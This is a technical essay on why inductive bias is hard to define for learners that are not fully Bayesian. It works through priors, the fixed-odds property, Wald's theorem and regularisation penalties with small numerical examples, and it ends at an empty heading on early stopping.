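# Why inductive bias is hard to define for learners that are not fully Bayesian

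## What inductive bias is and why every learner has one

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the training data. A finite set of examples doesn't determine what happens on inputs outside the set, so a program that gives an answer there must rely on something besides the examples. If the learner follows Bayes' rule, most of its bias is in the prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that the user fixes before seeing the data. A neural network's bias comes from several parts of the training acting together, and it is much less clear that a single object can describe it.

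### Learning algorithms, losses and weights

A learning algorithm is a map from data to a function. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, describes it as a procedure that uses data to select a hypothesis from a set of candidates, the hypothesis space. The data are examples, each an input paired with its correct output (the target, or label). The function accepts any input of the same kind and returns a prediction. Many algorithms also make random choices. Neural network training, for example, usually starts from random numbers and processes the examples in random order. Such an algorithm maps data and random choices to a function, so two runs on the same data can produce different functions.

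Neural networks, and many simpler models, compute their predictions from adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the targets, for instance the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. The starting weights are called the initialisation. A penalty is a term that the designer adds to the loss, such as a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, so that training produces smaller weights but fits the targets less closely. The training procedure consists of all these parts and the rule for when to stop.

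A very small case shows the problem. Take a model with two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results, so that its prediction is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Give it one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The squared loss is (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², which is zero exactly when w1 + 2·w2 = 5. This is one equation in two unknowns, and its solutions form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. Each point on the line is an interpolating solution, meaning a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly. Now ask for a prediction on the new input (1, 0). The answer is simply w1, and it differs from point to point:

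| w1 | w2 | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The last column can contain any number, because for every value of w1 there is a value of w2 that fits the data exactly. The loss is zero everywhere on the line, so it does not distinguish between rows. If a training procedure returns one row, some part of the procedure other than the loss determines which one.

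### Bias as missing premises

Tom Mitchell gave inductive bias its standard definition, first loosely and then formally. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his 1980 version as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. His textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the formal version. Let L(x, D) be the label that a learner L gives to an input x after training on the examples D. The inductive bias of L is a minimal set of assertions B such that B, D and x together logically imply L(x, D) for every target concept, set of examples and input. In other words, the bias consists of the premises one would have to add to turn the learner's guesses into deductions. For example, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias*, someone who sees one white swan and concludes that the next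 will be white needs the extra premise that all swans are the same colour.

Mitchell's running example concerns the days on which a person enjoys a water sport. Six attributes describe each day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. Suppose the person enjoyed two days, both sunny and warm with normal humidity, which differed in wind, water temperature and forecast. A learner must predict whether the person will enjoy a third day that is also sunny and warm with normal humidity, but has a new combination of the other three attributes. Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm considers only concepts that are conjunctions of conditions, such as "sunny and warm". It keeps every conjunction that agrees with the examples, and labels a new day when they all classify it the same way. No conjunction that accepts both of the first two days can contain a condition on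 wind, water temperature or forecast, because the two days had different values for those attributes. So every remaining conjunction accepts the third day. The label follows deductively from the examples and the premise that the true concept is a conjunction, and this premise is the algorithm's inductive bias.

Without the premise, the deduction fails. If the true concept could be any set of days, then each candidate that fits the examples and includes the third day has a counterpart that differs only in excluding that day. The same holds for any other new day, so exactly half the candidates that fit the examples include it, and the algorithm always answers "don't know". Mitchell's rote learner, which stores its examples and labels only what it has stored, also has no bias and never generalises. Strictly, then, a bias is necessary only for learners that predict labels for new inputs.

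The definition suits candidate elimination better than it suits most other learners. Find-S, another of Mitchell's algorithms, returns the narrowest conjunction that covers the positive examples and labels every day outside it negative. It would label the third day negative after seeing the first of the two enjoyable days, but positive after seeing both. A valid deduction stays valid when premises are added, so no consistent list of plain assertions about the true concept can yield both answers. One has to add a default, roughly "a day is negative unless the examples and the other assumptions imply that it is positive". Similarly, a procedure that settles on a value of w1 in the two-weight model after one example will usually have to change it after another. Learners that make random choices are even harder to describe this way, because two runs on the same data can give conflicting answers,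 and no assertion about the target can entail both.

### Restriction and preference, representation and procedure

This difficulty stems from a distinction that Mitchell's textbook also draws, between restriction bias and preference bias. A restriction bias excludes some functions from consideration, while a preference bias keeps every function but ranks some ahead of others. Riddle (1999), in course notes that follow the textbook, contrasts candidate elimination with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees (charts of successive multiple-choice questions). Candidate elimination searches the whole of a hypothesis space that omits some functions, so its bias comes entirely from those omissions. ID3 searches only part of a space that includes every function, starting with simple trees and moving towards complex ones, so its bias comes entirely from the search order. Riddle considers a preference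 bias more desirable. A restriction that leaves out the true function makes it unlearnable, whereas enough data can still overcome a preference against it.

Many learners have both a restriction bias and a preference bias. Riddle's example is a linear model with a rule for tuning its weights, and the two-weight model is another. Its form restricts it to functions that are linear in the two inputs. This rules out many functions but still leaves a line of exact fits, and only a preference can choose among them. Large neural networks are restricted even less, since they can fit even random labels. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) accordingly find almost no restriction bias in networks that fit their data perfectly and still predict well. The bias that matters in these networks is how training chooses among the functions that fit the data exactly.

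Gordon and desJardins divide the subject along a different line, according to where in the learner the bias sits. A representational bias defines the space of hypotheses: the language for stating them, and the features that the language may mention. A procedural bias determines the order in which the learner moves through that space. Their illustration of how much the representation matters uses toy blocks. A small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour as features may conclude that small blue blocks are stable; a learner that can use only shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit both examples, and they part company over a small blue sphere. For neural networks, Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, counts the class of models as representational bias and puts the learning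 rule and the loss function under procedural bias, so that choosing squared over absolute error is already a bias of this kind. (In the two-weight example that particular choice does not settle the tie by itself, because both losses are zero on exactly the same line.)

Writers do not consistently treat restriction as a matter of representation and preference as a matter of procedure. Gordon and desJardins list a preference for simple hypotheses among the procedural biases. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* separates preference from procedure for decision trees: it calls favouring smaller trees a preference bias, and the dependence of the final tree on how the algorithm searched a further "search bias". This distinction is useful because one can state a preference for small trees without mentioning any algorithm, whereas it may be impossible to describe a search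 bias without describing the search.

The parts also affect one another. Gordon and desJardins warned in 1995 that representational and procedural biases might reinforce each other or conflict, and could name only two studies of this interaction. Sterkenburg and colleagues give an example from current neural networks, where the optimiser may reach only some of the functions that the architecture can express, making the effective class smaller than the nominal one.

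### Two other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" for a kind of error. Griffiths defines a learner's statistical bias at an input x as f(x) − E[h(x)], the true value minus the learner's prediction averaged over all the training sets it might have received. This quantity depends on the true function f. A learner that always returns a straight line has little statistical bias when f is straight and a lot when f is strongly curved, but its inductive bias towards straight lines is the same in both cases. In social and political usage, "bias" means unfair treatment of a group of people. A learner's inductive bias may contribute to such treatment, but the technical term doesn't imply that it does.

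### No free lunch, and how far the lesson goes

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, bear on whether a learner could have a bias so mild that it does well everywhere. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories, and there are 128 possible learners because a learner makes one of two predictions for each of seven possible pasts. For any learner, exactly one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit, because each prediction fixes which outcome would count as a hit. Every learner is therefore right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three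 and never in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every learner has an expected error of one half, including a learner that always predicts a break in the pattern so far.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, is no better justified than choosing the method that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this inference. They argue that giving all histories equal weight is a very strong assumption, because it makes every future outcome fifty-fifty regardless of the past, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert held that users of an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must instead justify both the equal weights and the idea that an objective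 distribution over learning problems exists. Their reply seems right, and it removes this reason for thinking that all learners are equally good.

A weaker result holds even if we don't assume that all labellings are equally likely. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. The proof still averages over all possible labellings, but only as arithmetic. If a learner's error on unseen inputs averages one half over all labellings, then its error is at least one half on some labelling, and a trivial learner that always returns that labelling makes no errors there. The result also holds for learners that make random choices. So no learner of this kind is universal, and each has an inductive bias that fits some problems and fails on others that another learner could have solved.

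Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods are not of this kind. These methods take both the data and a model (a class of candidate functions) that the user supplies, and they can be judged relative to that model. For example, empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the function in the class with the fewest training errors, has a guarantee relative to the class. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error rate of the chosen function exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of functions in the class and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite rule, which chooses the function with the most training errors, has an expected error rate within the same margin of the worst function's. Empirical risk minimisation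 is therefore justified relative to the class, but, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) emphasises, the class itself has no absolute justification, because any class works badly in some situations.

This defence works best when the user supplies the bias as a separate input, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that deep learning does not fit that description. Running gradient descent until no training errors remain is a form of empirical risk minimisation, but the class of functions that a large network can express is far too broad to represent anyone's assumptions about the problem. Two procedures may reach zero training error in the same class and then predict very differently on new inputs. In this setting, Sterkenburg and Grünwald find "no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm". One can always call the full training procedure the bias, but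 then one has to run the procedure to find out what it will predict. A list of assertions cannot express the bias either when the learner ranks functions instead of excluding them. This leaves open the question of how to write down a learner's preference.

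## The Bayesian case: bias as a prior

In Bayesian learning, one writes down a preference by giving every function h in the hypothesis space a number, its prior probability p(h). The likelihood p(d | h) is the probability of observing the data d if h is the true function. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each function given the data:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) · p(h′)

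The sum is over every function h′ in the space, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To predict the label of a new input, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the functions that return 1 for that input, and does the same for 0.

### A worked case: OR and XOR

A Boolean function of two inputs takes two bits and returns one. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. OR returns 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR returns 1 when exactly one is. If the labels contain no errors, the likelihood is one for a function that agrees with every example and zero for any other. After the examples 00→0 and 01→1, four functions remain. The table gives an assumed prior for these four and shows how their probabilities change after those two examples and then after a third, 10→1.

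| Function | Label for 10 | Label for 11 | Prior | After two examples | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.3125 | 5/6 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 1/6 |
| Copy the second input | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second input and not the first | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.375 | 0 |

The first two examples rule out the other twelve functions, which had the remaining 0.68 of the prior. The third example leaves only OR and XOR, which together had 0.12. Dividing their prior probabilities by 0.12 gives OR a probability of 5/6, so the learner predicts 1 for the input 11 with probability 5/6. None of the examples included that input, so the learner's confidence in this prediction comes entirely from the prior.

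### The fixed-odds property

If we divide Bayes' rule for one function by Bayes' rule for another, the denominators cancel:

p(h₁ | d) / p(h₂ | d) = [p(d | h₁) / p(d | h₂)] × [p(h₁) / p(h₂)]

When the two functions predict the data equally well, the first factor is one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In the table, OR is five times as probable as XOR before the data, after two examples and after three, although both probabilities change. We call this the fixed-odds property, meaning that data which two hypotheses predict equally well do not change a Bayesian's relative odds between them.

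The converse also holds when labels are error-free. Suppose a learner returns a probability distribution over the functions that fit its data, and gives every function some probability when it has no data. If new data never change the odds between two functions that both still fit, then the learner's distribution after any data set is its no-data distribution with the functions that don't fit removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This is what Bayes' rule gives with the no-data distribution as the prior.

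A Bayesian learner takes far fewer numbers to describe than an arbitrary one. Each of the four inputs can be unlabelled, labelled 0 or labelled 1, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible data sets. An arbitrary learner could respond to each in its own way, and listing all its responses takes 175 independent numbers. A Bayesian learner needs only 15, because a prior of 16 probabilities, which must add up to one, summarises its whole preference. The user can write down this prior before seeing any data.

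### What else carries bias

The likelihood also affects how functions rank in the posterior. Suppose that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the function that always returns 1 has a prior probability of 0.20. OR and XOR fit all three examples, so each has a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729. The constant function contradicts 00→0, so its likelihood is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Multiplying by the priors gives about 0.0146 for XOR and 0.0162 for the constant function, so the constant function is now more probable than XOR. The odds of OR to XOR are still 5 to 1, but we could not have known from the prior alone that a function that contradicts an example could rank above one that fits them all.

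For neural networks, the user usually puts the prior on the weights. The prior probability of a function is then the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) takes the distribution of the starting weights as the prior, and counts the scale of those weights and the network's architecture, depth and width as parts of the hypothesis. It also treats the link between the network's output and the observed label as an assumption, for example that the label equals the output exactly or with random noise added.

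A restriction bias appears in the prior as a probability of zero for every function outside the hypothesis class. A perceptron, one of the simplest networks, provides an example. It returns 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that if the distribution of the random weights is symmetric about zero, the number of possible inputs for which a perceptron with n inputs returns 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With two inputs, OR is the only function it can compute that returns 1 three times, so OR has a prior probability of 1/4. XOR has a probability of zero because no choice of weights computes it, so after the three examples, a learner with this prior predicts 1 for the input 11 with certainty.

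Approximating the posterior adds a further bias. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* concludes that exact Bayesian learning with neural networks is impractical for data sets of reasonable size. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) covers several substitutes, including the Laplace approximation, which fits a single bell curve around one peak of the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks, the curve describes only the one where the search for a peak ended. Two users with the same prior, likelihood and data can then make different predictions.

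### Three senses of "prior"

In the blog post *Prior, “Prior” and Bias*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford distinguishes three ways of preferring one predictor to another. A Bayesian prior is a belief about which distribution generates the data. A "prior" in quotation marks, as in prediction bounds, is how much one hopes a classifier will predict well. A bias is any way of preferring one predictor to another, and it is often implicit in the algorithm. One of Langford's examples is stopping the training of a neural network early.

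The "prior" in a prediction bound need not represent a belief. Suppose a user divides a total weight of one among a list of classifiers before seeing n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every classifier h on the list is at most its error rate on the examples plus √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where P(h) is its weight. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 1.6 percentage points for a weight of 0.10 and 1.9 for a weight of 0.02. The guarantee holds for any weights chosen in advance, and a poor choice only widens the margin for the classifiers that turn out to be useful.

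A Bayesian who replied to Langford's post objected to talk of a distribution that generates the data, and saw only a slight difference between the belief and the hope. Both use the same mathematical object. But a bias in Langford's broad sense may not involve a distribution at all, and this is the sense in which every learner that generalises has an inductive bias.

### How a learner can fail to be fully Bayesian

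One departure is to return a single function instead of averaging. After two examples in the table, the most probable function is "second input and not the first", which returns 0 for the input 11. But the functions that return 1 for that input have a total probability of 0.5625, so a learner that keeps only the most probable function predicts 0 where the full Bayesian learner favours 1. Its choices still follow a ranking that the prior fixes in advance, and training with a penalty often selects a function in this way. Another learner might draw one function at random from the posterior. Over many runs, the frequencies of the functions it returns have the fixed-odds property, which is why some experiments compare networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with samples from a posterior.

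A learner's predictions may also depend on the order of the data. If the examples are independent given the true function, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, so reordering the examples doesn't change it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, build on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that gives the converse. Under mild conditions, if reordering never changes the probability that a learner assigns to a sequence of examples, then some prior over models of independent examples reproduces its predictions.

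Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of this for language models that predict from examples in their prompt. If a model generates further examples itself and adds them to the prompt, its prediction should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of the time failed this test in some settings, particularly over long runs of generated examples. Order-dependence counts against a learner only where the order carries no information. A Bayesian weather forecaster, for example, has good reason to use the order of past observations. Shuffling the examples before training removes the effect of their original order on the distribution of results, but it does not guarantee fixed odds.

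Early stopping makes the result depend on the length of training, which does not appear in Bayes' rule. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves straight towards (1, 2). If it stops halfway, at (0.5, 1), it predicts 2.5 for the training input instead of 5. A Bayesian with independent standard normal priors on the two weights and a label noise variance of 5 would have exactly (0.5, 1) as the posterior mean. If we double the training input to (2, 4) and train for the same time, in very small steps, training closes 15/16 of the gap to the target instead of half. To match this, the Bayesian with the same prior needs a noise variance of 4/3. The same stopping time therefore corresponds to different assumptions about noise for different inputs.

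Finally, the odds may shift with the data. A learner might give OR and XOR odds of 5 to 1 after two examples and 2 to 1 after a third. If both functions predicted the third example correctly, no prior can produce both odds. This can happen when a designer chooses the prior after looking at the data, or when the examples change the course of training. No single object chosen beforehand can then summarise the learner's preference, because any description of that preference has to refer to the data.

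### Wald's theorem and the claim that every sensible learner is Bayesian

One could object that this distinction matters little, because every sensible learner is Bayesian for some prior, whether or not its designer had one in mind. The best support for this comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In his framework, the world is in one of several possible states, and a procedure turns observations into actions. A procedure's risk in a given state is its expected loss there. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. A Bayes procedure minimises the average risk, weighted by some prior over the states. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under certain conditions, for every procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose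 risk is no higher in any state.

When there are only two states, the result can be shown in a graph. Each procedure is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical. Because one can choose between procedures at random, the points fill a convex region. An admissible procedure lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives a weight to each state. These weights are the prior, and the procedure minimises the average risk under them.

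The argument works for any finite number of states if losses are finite. As Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain, every admissible procedure is then Bayes, and every Bayes procedure whose prior gives each state some probability is admissible. Infinite sets of states need further conditions. One of Wald's versions assumes that:

- the states form a closed and bounded set in ordinary finite-dimensional space;
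- the observations have probability densities that vary continuously with the state and the observation together;
- the loss varies continuously with the state, and the set of actions is compact (roughly, finitely many actions come close to matching all the others in loss);
- each prior has a unique best procedure.

Without such conditions, an admissible procedure may not be Bayes. In Duanmu and Roy's example, the sample mean is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. Given one observation x with variance 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is x·K/(K + 1). This is 0.9x for K = 9 and 0.99x for K = 99, but it never reaches x, so the sample mean, which here is x itself, is only a limit of Bayes procedures. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link between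 admissibility and Bayes optimality in general by allowing priors that give some states an infinitely small probability, a much broader notion of a prior than the ordinary one.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem supports the objection less than it seems to, because it implies only that admissible learners are Bayesian. Admissibility is often hard to establish, and Duanmu and colleagues point out that it is still an open question for the Graybill–Deal estimator, a well-studied way of combining several normal samples that share a mean. For a learner that is not admissible, the theorem guarantees only that some Bayesian procedure does at least as well.

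The theorem also applies to each sample size separately, so the prior may differ from one to the next. A standard example is estimating a coin's probability of heads from n tosses. The estimate (heads + √n/2) / (n + √n) minimises the worst-case squared error and is admissible for every n. It is the Bayes estimate for the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which changes with n, so no single prior describes the rule at every sample size. For four tosses, the prior is flat. For a hundred, its density is about 60 times as high for a fair coin as for one that lands heads 90% of the time.

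### How far a Bayesian can mimic other learners

Wald's theorem concerns only good procedures. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* proves a result that also covers bad ones, provided that a computer can run them. The learner can be any program that predicts each bit in an endless stream from the bits before it, even if it sometimes runs forever without answering. For every such program, there is a computable prior over streams under which the program's prediction is always the more probable next bit. Where the program gives no answer, the prior gives even odds.

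The proof builds the prior by running the program. The probability that the next bit is 0 starts at one half. If the program predicts 0 after k steps, the probability rises by 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, and if it predicts 1, the probability falls by the same amount. For example, a prediction of 0 after five steps gives a probability of 0.500001. This prior matches the program's predictions, but it is no easier to describe than the program, because one has to run the program to find out what the prior is.

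Mimicry is this easy because the data always arrive in the same order. If the four inputs of a Boolean function always came in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, there would be 15 situations in which to predict the next label (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), and a prior over the 16 functions also has 15 free numbers. Any set of next-label probabilities would then correspond to some prior. If the examples can be any subset of the inputs, describing an arbitrary learner takes 175 numbers. A prior with 15 free numbers can't reproduce every such learner, so the fixed-odds property becomes a real constraint.

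Belot also shows that a Bayesian learner can match another learner's predictions without having the confidence or background knowledge that people usually expect a prior to express. A stream is self-describing if the number of 0s before its first 1 is the code number of a program that generates the stream. A simple learner can predict any such stream with just one mistake by predicting 0 until a 1 appears, counting the 0s, and then running the program with that number. A computable Bayesian learner can also learn to predict all these streams correctly, but it can't become confident about all of them. On some, its probabilities keep returning to almost exactly one half, however much data it has. Its prior must also give some probability to streams that no program generates, even if the learner's designer knows that a program generated the data.

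### What a matching prior tells us

Some prior always matches a single training run, because a prior can put all its probability on the function that the run returned. Calling a network Bayesian in this sense adds no information beyond its output. The claim is informative when one prior and a fixed likelihood account for the learner's responses to many overlapping data sets. Researchers can then measure the odds on some data sets and predict the responses to others, and a wrong prediction refutes the claim.

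Griffiths describes an experiment meant to measure people's prior. Each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from examples, and their responses became the examples for the next participant. If every learner draws a hypothesis from the posterior, each hypothesis appears at the end of a long chain with its prior probability. Of 32 chains of nine people, 28 ended with a rising straight line and the other four with a falling one. This suggests that people strongly favour rising lines, but reading the frequencies as a prior assumes that the participants were Bayesian. Chains of non-Bayesian learners can also settle into a stable pattern, so a stable pattern does not confirm that the participants were Bayesian.

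A prior that passes such tests may not resemble anything inside the learner. Griffiths stresses that a person's prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis seem plausible, including experience in other domains and limits on memory. A matching prior also does not show that the learner's preference suits the problem.

Griffiths also suggests, following earlier work, that one can interpret the usual training of neural networks as using a uniform prior over the functions the network can express. This may be a fair description when the data single out one best function. But when many functions fit the data perfectly, a uniform prior gives them all the same posterior probability, so in the two-weight example, neither the prior nor the loss determines the choice among exact fits.

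## Explicit regularisation: when a penalty acts like a prior

A designer who wants training to prefer some exact fits over others can add a penalty to the loss. Researchers call this explicit regularisation because the designer writes the preference into the quantity that training minimises. A penalty often corresponds to a prior, but only under certain conditions, and the correspondence concerns only one point of the posterior.

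### From penalty to prior

Suppose the loss L(w) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, apart from a constant. The squared loss ½(prediction − target)² has this form when the target equals the prediction plus normal noise with a variance of one. If R(w) is the penalty, then

exp(−L(w) − R(w)) = exp(−L(w)) · exp(−R(w))

The first factor on the right is proportional to the likelihood. If the prior density is proportional to exp(−R(w)), the product is proportional to the posterior density. The left-hand side is largest where L + R is smallest, so minimising the loss plus the penalty finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori estimate.

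Two penalties are especially common. Ridge regression adds ½λ(w1² + w2²), where λ sets the penalty's strength. The matching prior on each weight is normal with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The lasso adds λ(|w1| + |w2|), and its matching prior on each weight is the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp point at zero and falls exponentially on both sides.

In the two-weight example the loss is ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)². With the ridge penalty, setting the two derivatives to zero gives λ·w1 = 5 − w1 − 2·w2 and λ·w2 = 2(5 − w1 − 2·w2). So w2 is twice w1, and the solution is

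(w1, w2) = 5/(5 + λ) · (1, 2)

For λ = 1 the solution is about (0.83, 1.67). As λ shrinks towards zero, it approaches (1, 2), the exact fit closest to the origin. At λ = 0 all the exact fits on the line tie again, but even an extremely weak penalty selects a single solution.

The lasso with λ = 1 gives a different solution, (0, 2.25). If w1 is zero, the loss plus the penalty is ½(2·w2 − 5)² + |w2|, which is smallest at w2 = 2.25, where the prediction is 0.5 short of the target. Raising w1 slightly from zero would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5 but raise the penalty at a rate of 1, and lowering w1 below zero would raise both, so w1 stays at zero. For the new input (1, 0), ridge predicts 0.83 and the lasso predicts 0.

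The matching prior also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. Practitioners often add the penalty R to the average loss over n examples instead of the sum. This objective has the same minimiser as the summed loss plus n·R, so the matching prior is proportional to exp(−n·R). If the penalty's coefficient stays fixed, this prior gets narrower with every new example, and no single prior describes the learner at all sample sizes.

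Even a fixed prior of this kind need not express a belief. In *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, Grosse (2013) generated data from a linear model with 100 weights and fitted the weights without a penalty, choosing the exact fit with the smallest weights when there was more than one. Test error rose as the number of examples approached 100, because matching every example then required very large weights. A ridge penalty removed this rise. So did a squared penalty centred on the true weights with their signs reversed, although with few examples it did worse than no penalty. Grosse concludes that the ridge penalty encodes knowledge of how the algorithm fails rather than of where good solutions lie. This contrast is slightly overstated, because even the misplaced penalty discourages very large weights, and the true weights were not very large.

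### The peak and the rest of the posterior

With the ridge penalty, averaging over the posterior gives the same prediction here as keeping only its peak, because the posterior is normal and so its mean is at its peak. With the Laplace prior, the two predictions differ widely. For λ = 1, the posterior mean of w1 is about 0.99, so a full Bayesian predicts about 0.99 for the input (1, 0), while the lasso predicts 0. The posterior density of w1 is highest at zero, but it falls more slowly on the positive side, halving about every 1.4 units compared with about every 0.5 on the negative side, which pulls the mean above zero. The lasso is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero, but these zeros appear only at the posterior's peak. The Laplace prior gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so no draw from the posterior would have one.

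The peak also depends on the parametrisation. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when the coordinates do. Suppose the posterior density of a positive weight w is w·e^(−w), which is highest at w = 1. If a programmer stores a = ln w instead, the density per unit of a is w²·e^(−w), which is highest at w = 2. The probability that w lies in any given interval is the same in both cases, and so is the mean of w.

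The effect is larger in neural networks because their functions depend on products of weights. If we write each weight of the two-weight model as a product, w = u·v, the model can still compute the same functions. For a given w, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|w|, reached when u and v have equal magnitude. A squared penalty ½λ(u² + v²) on the factors is therefore at least λ|w|, and minimising the loss plus this penalty gives the lasso solution. At λ = 1, moving the squared penalty from the weights to their factors changes the solution from (0.83, 1.67) to (0, 2.25).

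A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Among all such rescalings, the smallest squared penalty depends on the product of the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights.

A Bayesian with standard normal priors on u and v has yet another preference, because the prior density at each w comes from all the pairs whose product is w, whereas the peak depends only on the pair with the smallest penalty. Integrating over these pairs gives w the density K₀(|w|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that is infinite at zero. The table compares this density with the normal and Laplace densities for λ = 1.

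| Prior on w | Density at 0.1 ÷ density at 1 | Density at 1 ÷ density at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Laplace | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of two normals | 5.8 | 3.7 |

The peak over u and v matches the one in the Laplace row, even though the prior on w is the one in the last row. As a function of w1 and w2, the density is infinite wherever either weight is zero, so it has no single highest point.

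Arbel and colleagues argue that the prior over functions matters most in practice, because it is often unclear what a prior on weights means. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related point about simplicity, that the same family of functions can be encoded by many different sets of parameters and no encoding is privileged. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter but infinite capacity in the sense of classical learning theory.

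A penalty on weights still ranks functions. A function's penalty can be defined as the smallest weight penalty of any weights that compute it. If training finds the global minimum of the loss plus the weight penalty, it never returns an exact fit when another exact fit has a lower function penalty. For the factored model, the function penalty is λ(|w1| + |w2|). This formula can be written down before seeing any data, so it describes the learner's preference even though the learner does not average over a posterior. For large networks, there is usually no guarantee that training reaches the global minimum, and the result may then depend on the path training takes as well as the function penalty.

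### What weight decay does to a preference over functions

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is the same as penalising the squared weights. In the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) works out the effect of weight decay on functions in a small network with binary inputs. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit tests a clause, such as "the first input is 1 and the second is 0", and the output is 1 if any of the chosen clauses holds (or, in a mirrored version, if none does).

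The squared penalty on the first layer equals the number of nonzero weights in that layer. Its smallest value for a given function is the number of conditions in the shortest formula of this kind. OR needs two conditions, "the first input is 1" and "the second input is 1". XOR needs four, because each of its two clauses must mention both inputs.

Mingard trained these networks with a sampling method that approximately draws weights from a posterior. With this method, the penalty changes the prior and the learner remains Bayesian. In Mingard's approximation, weight decay multiplies the probability of each function that fits the data by a factor proportional to e^(−λK), where K is the number of conditions in the function's shortest formula. This raises the odds of OR to XOR by a factor of e^(2λ) whatever the data, so the fixed-odds property still holds. The approximation assumes that the smallest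 weights that compute a function contribute most of its probability. This assumption is least likely to hold when λ is small, because there are far more settings with larger weights.

The experiments used seven inputs and parity functions, which return 1 when an odd number of the first k inputs are 1. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits, but never did better than chance on six or seven. With weight decay (λ = 0.01), they learned the one-bit parity perfectly from 64 examples, and their accuracy improved for parities of up to four bits. On the four-bit parity, the weights came to match the shortest formula exactly, including all eight of its clauses. The networks still failed on the longest parities. The shortest formula for the seven-bit parity has 448 conditions, against 32 for four bits, so the penalty disfavours the correct answer.

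In these results, a penalty acts as a prior over functions. The setting makes this possible because the weights are discrete and the learner samples from a posterior. Mingard notes that the training methods do not capture all the properties of stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the optimisers practitioners use on continuous networks.

### Early stopping as a penalty

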